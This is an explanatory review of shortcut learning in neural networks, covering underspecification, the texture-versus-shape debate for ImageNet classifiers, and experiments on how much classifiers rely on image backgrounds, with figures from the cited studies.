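# Shortcut learning and simplicity bias: how neural networks choose among features that fit the data

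## What is a shortcut, and what could explain it?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to solve its training task with a rule that its designers did not intend and that fails when conditions change. Most research on it concerns neural networks, the programs behind current image recognition and language processing. A network that labels photographs of cows correctly may be responding to the grass, in which case it will miss a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described a network that detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals, but much less well in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

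Animals do something similar, which comparative psychologists call unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour. Rats have only crude colour vision, and in the anecdote they turned out to be using the smell of the paint.

Researchers disagree about why a network ends up with such a rule. A common explanation is that several rules fit the training data equally well and training favours the simplest, a tendency called simplicity bias. But the unintended rule may instead have been more accurate on the training data, and in some cases the network may have been unable to compute the intended rule.

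### Training, testing and distribution shift

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might label photographs of birds as "land bird" or "water bird". A neural network learns a rule for doing this from a training set of photographs with their correct labels. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make its outputs match the labels. The loss measures the mismatch. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for weights that make the average loss on the training set small. The usual method is gradient descent, which changes all the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

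The photographs come from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, that makes some kinds of picture common and others rare. Ducks mostly appear on water and sparrows mostly on land, so the background is correlated with the label. The bird itself is the intended feature, or core feature, which is the property the designers want the classifier to use for its predictions. The background is a spurious feature, which is one that is correlated with the label in the training data but not in some conditions where people will use the classifier.

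Designers normally check a classifier by setting aside a random portion of their photographs before training and measuring accuracy on that portion. This is called held-out testing, or i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) testing. It can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training set, but not that it relies on the background, because the held-out photographs also show ducks on water. Detecting that reliance requires a distribution shift, which is a change in the source of the inputs, such as a batch of photographs of ducks on lawns.

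An average can hide a great deal here. If 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, a classifier that looks only at the background scores 95%, and gets every duck on a lawn wrong. Photographs in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label make up the minority groups, and researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. For the background classifier it is zero. (The Waterbirds benchmark, which many later experiments use, has this design.)

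A network's model class is the set of all functions it could compute, one for each setting of its weights. Its inductive bias is whatever in the architecture, initial weights, loss or optimiser makes it prefer one fitting function to another. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, separates hard restrictions, which remove functions from the model class, from soft biases, which keep every function available but favour some of them. In his running example of curve fitting, a hard restriction allows only straight lines and gentle curves, while a soft bias allows polynomials of very high order but penalises higher-order terms more heavily. If the data fall on a straight line, the second method also returns a straight line, although countless wiggly curves would pass through the same points. This is a simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by the order of the polynomial.

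Wilson regards a bias toward simple functions as a large part of why neural networks generalise at all. This bias explains their success on the training distribution, but the simplest function that fits the data may not be the one the designers wanted.

### Which rules count as shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues group the rules a classifier might follow by the tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training set. Some fit the training set but fail on held-out data because they rely on overfitting features, such as accidents of particular pictures. Shortcuts pass both tests but fail on out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data, which differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule passes all three tests.

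They illustrate the scheme with a small experiment. They trained a three-layer fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When they broke the link between position and category, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had learned the positions. Shape or the number of white pixels would have worked equally well in training, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image, and by their account this hard restriction on the model class would have prevented it from using location as a shortcut.

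Which rule is "intended" depends on who is judging, as Geirhos and colleagues concede. They also concede that for complex problems nobody can write the intended rule down, which is why people train networks to solve them. A failed test is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the task was meant to cover the changed conditions. A bird classifier's failure on white noise, for example, is not evidence of a shortcut.

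Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no agreed formal definition of a shortcut and list three usages: a feature that gives high accuracy on i.i.d. data but fails under distribution shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. The first has a practical advantage, since one can test for it by behaviour without first establishing what causes what. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut more narrowly, as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. Under this definition every shortcut is simpler than the intended rule, so to test whether networks take shortcuts because shortcuts are simple, it is better to leave simplicity out of the definition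 and measure it separately.

### Underspecification and structural conflict

Held-out testing leaves room for shortcuts because many different functions can pass it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made the point formally. Let F be the model class and P the training distribution. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on a fresh example from P,

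R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is the photograph, Y its label and ℓ the loss. Now take all the predictors in the class whose risk is close to the lowest attainable:

F⋆ = { f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest risk in F + ε }.

(The tolerance ε makes precise what D'Amour and colleagues call "similar" risk.) Training is underspecified if it could return many different members of F⋆. This is harmful when those members behave differently on distributions other than P. F⋆ may well contain a predictor that uses the bird, but a procedure that checks only the risk on P can't distinguish it from one that uses the water.

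The same thing happens in far simpler models. D'Amour and colleagues use a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 4 gives growth of 0.25 a day, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 10. In their simulation, two such pairs fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure's starting point determined which pair it returned.

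They contrast this with what they call structural failure, or structural conflict, in which the most accurate predictor on the training distribution must use the spurious feature, so a predictor with the intended behaviour scores worse. Their example comes from dermatology. Doctors had drawn ink markings around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs came to rely on the ink. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show. If so, the ink carries information that the lesion itself does not, and any predictor with the lowest possible risk has to use it.

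The two explanations predict different results when training is repeated. Under structural conflict, networks from identical training runs should share the same defect. Under underspecification, they may score the same on held-out data but behave differently on other data, and D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by changing only the random seed. Such differences are good evidence of underspecification, but their absence is weak evidence against it, because a learner with a strong enough inductive bias would pick the same member of F⋆ every time.

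The question is then how strong the bias is, and early accounts were inconsistent about it. D'Amour and colleagues describe the returned predictor as an arbitrary choice from F⋆. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the review by Geirhos and colleagues, states that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer location to shape in the stars and moons example, but later states that deep networks always learn the easiest possible solution. Both claims can be true only if location and shape are equally easy to learn, which nobody had shown.

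### Expressible, learnable, decodable, used

People often conflate four claims that need different evidence when they say that a network "can" or "cannot" recognise a bird, or that it "knows" what a bird looks like.

A feature is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training can find that setting. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that the gap between the two can be enormous for the parity function, which gives whether the number of −1s among k chosen inputs, each +1 or −1, is even or odd. A network with one hidden layer of k + 1 units can compute parity exactly. But when gradient descent with small random perturbations starts from ordinary random weights, the objective, which is 0 for a useless network and −1 for a perfect one, stays within exp(−k/18) of zero with high probability, unless the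 number of steps or some other parameter is exponentially large in k. The proof covers one simple kind of network with one objective, and the paper notes that contrived architectures can learn parity. Still, the result shows that a network can fail to learn a function it is able to compute.

The remaining two claims concern a network after training. A feature is decodable if researchers can read it from the network's activations, the intermediate values computed on the way to an output. They usually check this with a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the activations as input. A feature is used if it drives the network's predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that a variable may be decodable but play no part in producing the behaviour. Its example is human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts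 of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies networks that count objects in images and reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what the networks use. In the final layer, probes recovered the count with high accuracy from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image ("patching") no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes found little information about the count there, so a weak probe result doesn't prove that a network doesn't use a feature.

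Researchers can test more directly whether a network uses a whole feature, such as the bird or the background. They show it photographs of every combination, including ducks on land and sparrows on water, and score its answers once against the bird and once against the background. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, expect high accuracy for the cue the network has learned and near-chance accuracy for the other. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that act on verbal instructions. It pairs each instruction with a visual cue that accompanied a different task in training, and counts how often the robot attempts that other task.

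### Four cases with one bird and one background

Let c be the label one would choose from the bird alone, and s the label one would choose from the background alone. Half the birds are land birds and half are water birds. Given the true label, c and s are independent, so a bird is no more or less likely to be hard to make out in a photograph whose background misleads.

(a) The bird and the background both always predict the label. They never disagree in the training set, so the labels don't determine how to classify a duck on a lawn. Four rules fit the data perfectly: follow the bird, follow the background, answer "water bird" if either points that way, or answer "water bird" only if both do. This is a pure case of underspecification, so which of the four rules the network learns must depend on its inductive bias.

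(b) The bird is right 90% of the time, perhaps because some birds are distant or half hidden, and the background is right 95% of the time. We can weight each cue by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong. The background's weight is ln(95/5) = 2.94 and the bird's is ln(90/10) = 2.20. When the two cues agree, their weights add up and they are right 99.4% of the time. When they disagree, the background outweighs the bird. Among 1,000 photographs we expect 140 disagreements, 95 with the background right and 45 with the bird right, so the best predictor follows the background and is right in 68% of them. This is structural conflict, in which a network that relies on the background is correctly following the ERM objective.

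(c) The bird predicts the label correctly in every photograph, and the background does so in 95% of them. A network that follows the background where the two disagree is now using the feature that fits the data less well, and it makes 50 errors in every 1,000 photographs that it would avoid by following the bird.

(d) The model class contains only functions of s. Imagine a classifier that receives nothing but the average colour of the photograph. However reliable the bird may be, no setting of the weights makes the output depend on it. The name for this is misspecification, or non-realizability: the intended rule lies outside the model class. (Mucsányi and colleagues use "misspecification" differently, for a model that has picked the wrong cue in an underspecified problem.)

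Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, worked out cases (b) and (c) for a linear classifier with logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. When the bird is an imperfect cue, the classifier learns the background rule exactly when the background is the more accurate cue in the training data. When the bird is always right, the background still gets some positive weight because it usually helps lower the loss, but it always gets less weight than the bird, and every classification is correct.

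Li's model receives c and s directly as two numbers of equal size. A real network has to extract both from pixels, and one may be much easier to extract than the other. A feature's predictivity is how well it predicts the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Only predictivity varies in Li's model, so if a real network relies on the background in case (c), a difference in availability is an obvious possible explanation.

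Li also distinguishes adopting the shortcut from being harmed by it. In case (b), if the background is still right 95% of the time wherever people use the classifier, following it is the better policy. If the background is right only 50% of the time, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the bird rule's stays at 90%.

Some formal definitions fit only part of this list, so adopting one excludes some explanations before we look at any network. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, in training but not in deployment, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. That describes the background in case (b). In cases (a) and (c), the bird already determines the label, so the background adds nothing and is not spurious by this definition. Li and colleagues require a core feature to match the true label on every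 input, so the bird in case (b) would not qualify.

### What more disagreeing examples should do

Suppose the designers start with 1,000 photographs and add 200 in which the bird indicates the correct label and the background indicates the wrong one. The table below shows how accuracy on the training set changes. For case (d), suppose also that the background indicated the correct label in 95% of the original photographs.

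| Case | Follow the bird | Follow the background |
|---|---|---|
| (a) both always right | 100% → 100% | 100% → 83% |
| (b) bird 90%, background 95% | 90% → 92% | 95% → 79% |
| (c) bird always right, background 95% | 100% → 100% | 95% → 79% |
| (d) only functions of the background | not available | 95% → 79% |

In case (a), adding a single photograph breaks the tie in principle, and the network should switch to the bird. In practice, a large network can memorise a few exceptions and keep using the background for everything else, so the number of photographs needed to make it switch is a rough measure of how strong the bias is. The prediction for case (c) is similar. The evidence already favoured the bird, and each added photograph is another exception the network has to memorise if it ignores the bird.

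Case (b) depends on where the new photographs come from. Adding more disagreements from the original source does not change the best rule, because the background is still right in 68% of them. Adding more than 50 disagreements chosen so that the bird is right does change it, because the background was right in 95 of the original disagreements and the bird in 45. Unlike in cases (a) and (c), the switch lowers accuracy on photographs from the original distribution, from 95% to 90%.

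In case (d), the added photographs only make the classifier worse. Accuracy falls even on the training set, and once the background is wrong as often as it is right for both kinds of bird, no rule based on the background alone does better than guessing. The parity result complicates this prediction, because the same errors would persist if the network could express the bird rule but not learn it. If extra examples don't help, one still needs a separate test of what the network can express.

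## Do image classifiers prefer texture to shape?

Shape and texture are harder to separate than a bird and its background, because they are both properties of the same object. In nearly every photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both match the label "cat", so high accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show which one a classifier uses.

Most experiments on this question use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. By 2018 there was some evidence against the long-held assumption that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The networks could still classify images whose overall shape had been scrambled, but did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and lose the texture.

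### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) put texture and shape in conflict. They collected ten pictures of objects on white backgrounds for each of 16 categories, such as cat, bottle and truck, making 160 in total. They also collected three pictures of textures per category, making 48. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no characteristic surface, so the "bottle" texture, for example, was a picture crowded with bottles.

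Geirhos and colleagues then merged pairs of pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a trained network's activations match one picture in content (roughly, what is where) and another in style (roughly, which local patterns occur, regardless of position). Merging a cat with elephant skin produces a cat-shaped figure with wrinkled grey skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and excluded from the analysis the 80 in which both cues came from the same category. They had kept only source pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so a network that missed the cat in a merged image had recognised it in the original picture.

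The shape bias of a classifier is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape is the number of images it assigns to the shape's category and n_texture the number it assigns to the texture's category. Ten people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons, had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Another group of people, with instructions to ignore the shape and click on the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

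The shape bias formula excludes every image on which the network's answer matches neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their own ResNet-50 and found that it chose the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%. That gives a shape bias of 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%, but on the other 40% of images the network's answer matched neither shape nor texture.

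### Is the preference in the network or in the data?

Geirhos and colleagues suspected the data. Networks restricted to small patches of the image reach high accuracy on ImageNet, so a learner that has found the textures may have little reason to learn anything else. They tested this by building Stylized ImageNet, in which style transfer replaces the texture of every ImageNet photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting. The label still goes with the shape, but the texture no longer predicts it. After training on these images, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. (They used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the test images, so the network could not have succeeded just by getting used to one method's quirks.)

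This shows that a ResNet-50 can both express and learn a rule based on shape, which rules out misspecification, at least to the extent that the cue-conflict images test for shape.

Training on stylized images carried over to ordinary photographs better than training on ordinary photographs carried over to stylized images. The network trained on stylized images had the correct label among its top five predictions for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, while a network trained on ordinary photographs did so for 16.4% of stylized images.

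Hermann and colleagues tested whether texture is easier than shape for these networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, once with shape as the correct label and once with texture, and compared how much data and training time each task needed. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. In these figures, shape and texture are the same 26 letters at different scales, and the best possible error rate is the same for both. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. This is decent evidence against a built-in preference for texture, though letters are much simpler than animals, and the relative availability of shape and texture may differ in photographs.

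A large part of the preference for texture comes from how people prepare the training photographs. In standard training, the network trains on a random crop of each picture, which may cover as little as 8% of it. A small crop of a dog is likely to contain fur and unlikely to contain the outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in the three other architectures they tested. In a separate series, they kept random cropping and added distortions one after another. Colour distortion raised the shape bias to 25.8%, then blur raised it to 30.7% and noise to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the picture raised it to 48.7%, and applying the distortions more often and training for longer raised it to 62.2%.

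The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching differently distorted views of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for ordinary supervised training in the same experiments. But supervised training with SimCLR's heavy distortions gave 40.4%. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation used in transformers, also made little difference (20.2% against 23.2%).

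So the preference depends mainly on the training images, but there are two possible reasons. Texture might be the more accurate cue on ImageNet, which has many dog breeds of similar shape, and that would be a structural conflict. Or the two cues might be about equally accurate, which would be underspecification. Hermann and colleagues found signs of a conflict. As shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2% in their series, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. But heavy distortion also makes training harder in other ways, so the use of shape may not have caused the drop.

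A later result suggests that much of the bias towards texture isn't needed for accuracy. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on images that started out blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and gradually became clear, following measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, ordinary training produced a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%, while the mildest version of the developmental schedule produced a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%. This points to underspecification, since the switch towards shape didn't reduce accuracy. Going further raised the shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

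In tests of this schedule on a smaller set of photographs, blur alone raised the shape bias only from 34% to 41%. The contrast step, which deletes the weak spatial frequencies in each picture, raised it to 73% on its own, and all three steps together raised it to 85%. Presenting the same degradations in random order gave a lower shape bias than presenting them in developmental order, so the effect depends partly on their order.

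### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original experiment itself. They make three objections to it:

- The texture in a cue-conflict image isn't pure texture. It brings colour with it, and also pieces of local shape, such as the contours of chair parts in a "chair" texture.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape is confined to the object. Convolutional networks pool evidence from all positions, so the texture has more votes.
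- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also object to forcing the classifier to choose between cues. A classifier may follow the more conspicuous cue when two disagree, yet depend mostly on the other in ordinary photographs. To measure that dependence, they degrade one cue at a time and record what share of the original accuracy remains.

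They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. For local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces were about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures from the same 16 categories. This time, people chose from written category names and had an extra button for "not clear". The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each classifier kept.

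| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
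| Swin transformer | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2 are newer convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and uses attention to exchange information between any two of them. CLIP learns by matching pictures to their captions.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet-50 depends on local shape rather than texture. It kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted, compared with 76% for humans. They also find that training can reduce this dependence. With a modern training recipe (stronger augmentation and regularisation, and a longer schedule), the same architecture kept 62% when local shape was disrupted, about as much as a vision transformer.

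We think the comparison between 80% and 28% is weaker than it looks, because the two manipulations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured the strength of each, using two indices of texture and two of shape. At almost the same setting as in the experiment, the bilateral filter left 52% of the measured texture, while shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the measured shape. Gaussian blur removes more texture (35% remains), but also removes a third of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that none of these operations isolates a cue, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges. Networks trained with augmentations that resemble the shuffling may cope better with those edges, whatever features they use.

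The choice of pictures is another limitation. For most categories, the researchers used the photographs that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. These pictures probably contain several strong cues, so losing any one of them would do less damage than usual. The selection also favours ResNet-50, which is one of the architectures tested.

A small loss of accuracy when a cue is suppressed is also only weak evidence that a classifier ignores that cue, because a classifier that can use either of two cues loses nothing when one of them disappears. The humans in the table kept over 96% of their accuracy without global shape and nearly 98% with reduced texture, and it would be odd to conclude that people use neither. A large loss is still good evidence that a classifier needs whatever the manipulation destroyed.

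Burgert and colleagues also used one standard recipe to train ResNet-50s on other kinds of images. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more performance under the texture filter than networks trained on everyday photographs, and those trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour. This fits the earlier evidence that the training images largely determine which cue a network relies on.

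### How good are the conflict images?

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in a sample of cue-conflict images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. This low agreement about texture makes a classifier's preference for it hard to interpret.

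They also tested how well a large set of networks recognised the shapes in the conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks' scores on the conflict shapes correlated with their scores on edge drawings but not with their scores on silhouettes. Style transfer thus seems to preserve local contours better than the overall outline, and a high shape bias may reflect little more than attention to edges.

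The scoring method also affects how strongly networks appear to prefer texture. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks answer with any label, the networks named the texture on 21% of the images and the shape on 4%, on average, a ratio of about five to one. When answers were restricted to a short list of categories, the figures were 30% and 20%, a ratio of one and a half to one.

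Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, provide the best support for the complaint about backgrounds. When they erased the texture outside the object in cue-conflict images, shape bias rose substantially across 86 models. For the ordinary networks that they compared with stylized versions, erasing this texture raised shape bias about as much as stylized training did. A sizeable part of the original result therefore came from texture outside the object.

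Shape bias has a further weakness because it is a ratio. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network can therefore raise its shape bias just by getting worse at texture. This seems to happen with adversarial training, which makes networks robust to tiny perturbations designed to fool them. Adversarial training raises shape bias on the cue-conflict images, but Kim and colleagues found that it did not improve recognition of either shape or texture on their own images.

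Those images show shape and texture separately, in categories chosen because one of the two is distinctive: clocks and hourglasses for shape, strawberries and brain coral for texture. Kim and colleagues score a network by how high it ranks the correct label among all its labels, and define texture preference as the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. We don't think this proves that the network has no preference, because the two cues never compete within a picture, and the set was built to make shape and texture about equally recognisable, which pushes a typical network's result towards 0.5.

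### Recognising an arrangement of parts

A test that requires classifiers to use shape, rather than comparing their use of shape and texture, avoids the problem with ratios. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A classifier can get both pictures right only by taking the arrangement of the pieces into account. The configural shape score is the percentage of pairs for which the classifier gets both pictures right. With nine animal categories, guessing would give a score of 1/81, or about 1.2%.

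ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, so changing the architecture alone helped little. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on pictures and captions, scored 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same as that of the transformer trained on labels (75.0% and 76.4%). DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels or captions, scored 61.1%. The best models approached human performance. The models also differ in how much data they were trained on, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training objective or the data caused the higher scores.

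Stylized training and adversarial training both raised shape bias a good deal but had little or no effect on this score. The 81% on Stylized ImageNet is therefore not evidence that the network learned to recognise whole shapes.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in one of DINOv2's middle layers. Its score dropped sharply when each patch could draw only on neighbours within one or two patches, but hardly changed when they blocked those neighbours and left only the distant patches. The low-scoring transformer trained on labelled data depended less on distant patches. These results are some evidence that a high score reflects the use of long-range arrangement, though the pictures are generated paintings of nine animals, and the unfamiliar style may account for some of the failures.

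The newer vision models also look more shape-oriented by other measures. CLIP comes closest to the human profile in Burgert and colleagues' table. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) they tested.

Large chat models did less well when Lu and colleagues gave them a harder test, IllusionBench, in which the elements of a scene together form a hidden shape. Even when prompted to look for the shape, GPT-4o found it in 15.2% of the pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 8.7% and one trained on stylized images 14.3%, while the ResNet-50 with the strongest developmental schedule reached 36.2%. The three chat models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may score differently.

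### Which claim survives

On one set of images in which texture and shape conflict, standard ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose texture more often than shape. This holds under every way of scoring those images that we have described, but the size of the preference changes with the texture in the background and the list of permitted answers. The preference is not inherent to convolutional networks, since changing only the training images can reverse it.

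The conflict images could not show that these networks rely mainly on texture in ordinary photographs. The suppression experiment is evidence against this, though not conclusive, because the filter left so much texture behind. The two kinds of experiment agree better on a different claim, that a ResNet-50 with standard training relies on local structure and makes little use of the overall arrangement. It kept 83% of its accuracy when the picture was shuffled in nine pieces and 28% when it was shuffled in 36, and it rarely solved both halves of an anagram. Whether to call this structure "texture" or "local shape" is partly a question of definition. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would say that it contains much local shape.

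It is less clear that relying on texture is a shortcut. Fur is part of a cat, unlike the water around a duck, and a classifier that uses it fails only where the fur is missing or misleading. That failure is serious if the task includes drawings. Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.6% of ImageNet photographs but only 22.4% of sketches of the same categories. Their most shape-biased network, with a shape bias of 62.2%, still recognised only 30.5% of the sketches.

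## How much do classifiers rely on backgrounds and other spurious cues?

If a classifier makes more mistakes when only an object's background changes, either it was relying on the original background or the new one makes the object harder to distinguish. Background experiments differ mainly in how well they separate these two explanations.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the composition. The pictures showed 15 classes of animal, such as bobcats and coyotes, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. Beery and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 13,553 pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those ten and on pictures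 from nine of the other locations.

The network misclassified 19.1% of the pictures from familiar locations and 41.0% of those from new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

To reduce the influence of the background, the researchers also trained and tested a network on pictures cropped to the animal. Its error rates were 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. More pictures from the same ten places would probably not have helped much, since training on all the available pictures instead of half raised accuracy at new locations only from 83.0% to 83.4%.

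We can't attribute the whole gap to backgrounds. A crop still contains some background, and a new location can also bring different lighting, a different type of camera and animals at unfamiliar distances.

Some use of the background may even have been justified. Each location had its own mix of species, so the scene gave some indication of which animal was likely. Many animals were blurred, badly lit or half hidden. When biologists could not identify an animal from one frame, they looked at clearer frames from the same sequence, which the network did not have. For those frames the label contains information that the animal's appearance does not, as in the structural conflict of case (b). (Researchers still use these pictures: *WildIng* (2026) combines them with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti to study shifts between regions.)

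### Swapping the background

Editing the pictures gives researchers more control over the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut out the object in each picture and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a class chosen at random. Both versions have rough edges and other traces of editing, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

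An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the backgrounds were replaced with others from the same class, and to 76.3% when they were replaced with random ones. The background's class therefore accounts for 6.0 percentage points of the drop in accuracy. Comparing random backgrounds only with the original pictures would have overstated this effect as 19.9 points.

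Across the architectures Xiao and colleagues tested, this gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes alone. They could not fully explain why the nine-class networks relied more on backgrounds. Training on finer categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training data made almost no difference.

They also measured how well networks can classify pictures from the background alone. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed reached 40–50% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. Part of that accuracy came from the size of the patch that replaced the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects, which could not have learned anything about backgrounds, still reached about 23% on the pictures without objects.

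The background is thus a much weaker cue than the object in this dataset, and a network that follows the background when the two conflict resembles case (c). But backgrounds seem to help a little on ordinary photographs. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on randomly paired objects and backgrounds, its accuracy on such pairs rose by 17.3 points, but its accuracy on the original pictures fell, perhaps partly because the training pictures were unnatural.

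Two other figures from this work sound more alarming, but neither measures typical reliance on the background:

- For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made the network name the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds. The most effective insect backgrounds each made the network call up to 52% of other objects insects.
- The networks "required" the background for about 35% of the pictures, meaning that they classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. This count includes failures caused by the cutting and pasting, which the same-class comparison would have removed.

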